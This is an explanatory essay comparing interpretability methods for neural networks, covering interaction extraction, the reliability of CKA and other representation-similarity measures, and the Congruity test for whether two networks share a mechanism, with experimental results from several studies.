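Interaction extraction uses only a model's scores on masked inputs, although Lou and colleagues describe shared interactions as evidence of similar "internal inference patterns". If we had a table of a language model's scores on all 1,024 masked versions of a prompt, we could calculate the interactions without the model. Any other model with the same scores would have the same interactions under the same extraction settings, even if its layers worked differently.

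Lou and colleagues treat interactions as primitive inference patterns because interactions reproduce the model's scores accurately, people can understand them as phrases, and only a few have large effects. All three are properties of the scores, so they hold equally for two models that produce the same scores in different ways. They support using interactions as a compact description of a model's behaviour, but they are not evidence about the steps that produce that behaviour.

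*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and check the result, and others look for duplicates by counting. If a sorting network and a counting network gave the same score for every masked list, they would have identical interactions. They might respond differently to a masked number, because the baseline value that replaces it isn't one of the numbers from 1 to 10. Any resulting difference in their interactions would reflect how they handle missing numbers, which may have little to do with sorting or counting.

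If two networks have different interactions, they compute different functions, so their weights or architecture must differ. The difference may be only in the output weights, as with the AND and OR networks. Shared interactions also rule out some explanations of how the networks work. For example, a model that responds to "boring" and "disappointing" only when both are present cannot be adding up a separate contribution from each word. But many mechanisms can remain possible.

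Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability. They describe interactions as "encoded by the entire ANN" (artificial neural network) and don't claim that they are located in particular neurons. This agrees with a functional interpretation, since the output depends on the whole network. They also argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions, unlike neurons, transfer between models. However, the input variables have the same names in both networks, while the neurons have no natural correspondence. We can therefore compare interactions without first matching them up, but this convenience doesn't make them more fundamental.

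Lou and colleagues argue more convincingly that shared interactions are easier to interpret than similar hidden activations. If two models share an effect of "fly" and "airspace", we know which words are involved and how much they change the score. We can't learn either from a CKA of 0.76. But they also suggest that advanced models move towards "consensus representations", and that claim would require evidence from the models' activations.

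### How reliable is CKA?

#### Deleting information that a network needs

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested representation measures in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those.

In one test, they took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its *principal components*, the directions in which the activations vary, starting with those along which they vary least. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. For each measure, they then checked when the difference from the original layer exceeded the normal difference between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

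| Measure | Components deleted before the difference was large enough | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA compares the directions in which two layers are most strongly correlated. The Procrustes distance measures how much two layers' activations still differ after rotating one layer's to fit the other's as closely as possible.

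CKA responds so late because it gives the largest components a great deal of weight. If we delete components from a layer, its CKA with the original layer is

√(Σ λ² for the remaining components / Σ λ² for all components),

where λ is the variance of a component. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting those 99 removes about half of the total variance, but CKA is still √(10,000/10,099), or 0.995.

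CKA did better than projection-weighted CCA in a test on BERT models trained with different random seeds. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 in one model was less similar to layer 7 in another than to any other layer in its own model. CKA distinguished the matching layer from layers 4 and 10. Ding and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance performed consistently well across their tests. On some tasks with unfamiliar data, however, none of the measures they tested predicted differences in accuracy better than chance.

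#### Changing activations without changing the function

Braun and colleagues studied two other ways of comparing activations, but their results also apply to CKA. One of these, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares tables of similarities between inputs, and for their networks these are the same tables that CKA uses, before centring. They changed the weights of linear networks step by step while keeping the outputs on the training data fixed. Without further restrictions on the weights, RSA scores went up and down unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones.

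The scores stayed constant among solutions with the smallest weights, and among those with the smallest combination of hidden activations and output weights. Solutions of the same type all share one table of similarities. The table differs between the two types, so comparing a solution of one type with a solution of the other gave an imperfect score even when both computed the same function.

Using linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's had a similar problem. The predictions were slightly better on average when the networks computed the same function, but their accuracy depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

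They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its activations to look like a picture of two elephants when displayed together for 1,024 images. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce representations like the elephant example. Braun and colleagues note that it may favour solutions with small weights, whose representations reflect the task. CKA could therefore be more informative about ordinary networks than these examples suggest, which would also explain why it matches layers so well. But we need to know how training restricts the activations before we can interpret a CKA score.

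#### Trained networks can look less similar than untrained ones

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, with those of FLAN-T5-base, a Google model that reads text in both directions. It also compared untrained versions of the two models, which had random weights.

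| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The last measure checks whether inputs have the same closest neighbours in both models. It is the only one that rates the trained models as more similar.

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few activations that are much larger than the rest. This is plausible because CKA gives so much weight to strong variation. But the high CKA of the untrained models could instead come from the small number of inputs. The comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, and each layer has several hundred neurons. With so few inputs for that many neurons, even random activations have a high CKA unless the calculation corrects for it.

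The choice of measure also affected a comparison between architectures. The study also included Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which, like Qwen2, process text from left to right. CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between these three models but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. For shared nearest neighbours, the ranges overlapped almost completely, with 0.19 to 0.43 between the three models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. Lou and colleagues also found that BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions, had low agreement with other language models. Both findings suggest that models with different architectures are less similar, but they involve different models, and the result for activations depends on using CKA.

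In another experiment, Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether similar activations have similar effects by training a small network to convert one model's activations into another's. For all three pairs of left-to-right models, the converted activations matched the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Inserting them into the second model changed its text as intended in 23.3% of trials for the pair from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with 0% for activations from an unrelated question. The success rate was 0% for the two pairs that ended in Mistral. These rates are imprecise because each pair had 30 trials, but they show that activations can be translated between two models without being interchangeable.

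### Direct comparisons between the methods

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also calculated CKA in their experiment on forgetting the digit 9. CKA showed a much less clear separation than tensor similarity did between the training stages with 9s and those without. They show the scores in a figure and describe the difference only in words.

This comparison applies CKA to the networks' final scores for the ten digits, so it compares two functional measures and does not test how well CKA works on hidden layers. Only some of the images are 9s, and only one of the ten outputs is the score for "9", so a change in how the network handles 9s may have little effect on CKA across all the outputs. A fairer comparison with the tensor slice for "9" would calculate CKA for that output alone, which is the squared correlation between two networks' scores for "9".

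Lou and colleagues do not compare kappa with CKA in their main results. They could use the same models and prompts to check whether the pairs of models with the highest kappa also have the highest CKA. A low correlation would be hard to interpret, because the worked cases show that the two methods can give conflicting results even when both are calculated perfectly.

Ding and colleagues' tests would be more informative. For example, we could delete components from one layer of a BERT model, pass the changed activations through the remaining layers, and extract interactions from the new outputs. The overlap measure would meet both of their requirements if overlap with the original model fell as accuracy fell, but stayed high between models trained from different seeds. Interactions should have an advantage on the first requirement, because deleting information that the output doesn't use leaves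 them unchanged.

### Testing for a common mechanism

Sun and Toneva want to find out whether two networks solve a task by the same method, even if we don't know what that method is. They call this *interpretive equivalence*. They reason that if two networks use the same method, versions of one network should be no easier to distinguish from the other network than from each other.

Their test, called *Congruity*, works as follows:

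1. Find components of each network that don't affect its answers on the task, and change or remove some of them. This produces new versions that should still use the same method.
2. Measure how well a linear regression predicts one version's hidden activations from another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether a version of network A is at least as close to another version of A as to a version of B. Do the same starting from B.
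4. Repeat this many times and calculate 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|, where p_A and p_B are the proportions of checks in which the answer was yes.

If the networks are indistinguishable, each proportion is about one half and the score is 1. If every version is closer to its own network, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0. Rescaling x₁x₂ in one of the AND networks would not change the score, because the regression can undo it.

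A weakness of the score is that it is also 1 when p_A is 1 and p_B is 0. This could happen if the versions of A were very similar to one another and the versions of B varied widely, so that B was closer to A than to its own versions. Reporting the two proportions separately would reveal such cases.

Sun and Toneva hand-wrote six programs for the lists of ten numbers, four that sort and two that count, and converted them into transformers. They made 100 versions of each, all at least 96% accurate. Versions of the same program scored high with one another. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. This is strong evidence that the test can separate methods that give nearly the same answers, at least when we know which versions use which method.

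Another test compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on the models' components had found that the two families solve this task differently. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's general next-word prediction scored 0.48 with its method for identifying parts of speech, slightly higher than the average score between different sorting programs. Sun and Toneva suggest treating the score as a matter of degree, but it isn't clear what 0.48 means for two tasks we would expect to differ in many ways.

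The test also requires some knowledge of each network's *circuit*, the components that produce its answers on a task. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva used circuits that others had found. If a circuit leaves out an important component, the new versions may no longer use the original method.

Sun and Toneva prove limits on what similar activations can establish. In simplified form, their upper limit is

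difference between methods ≤ spread of A's versions + spread of B's versions + difference in activations + error terms.

The spread is the greatest distance between any two versions that use the same method. If the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5 and the activations differ by only 0.1, the methods could differ by 1.0 or more. The lower limit implies that the methods must differ if the activations differ by more than the errors and the differences in output can explain.

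We could combine the two approaches by extracting interactions from GPT-2 and Pythia on the sentences about John and Mary. If both families responded to the same combinations of words despite their score of 0.13, they would be an example of language models that share interactions but use different mechanisms.
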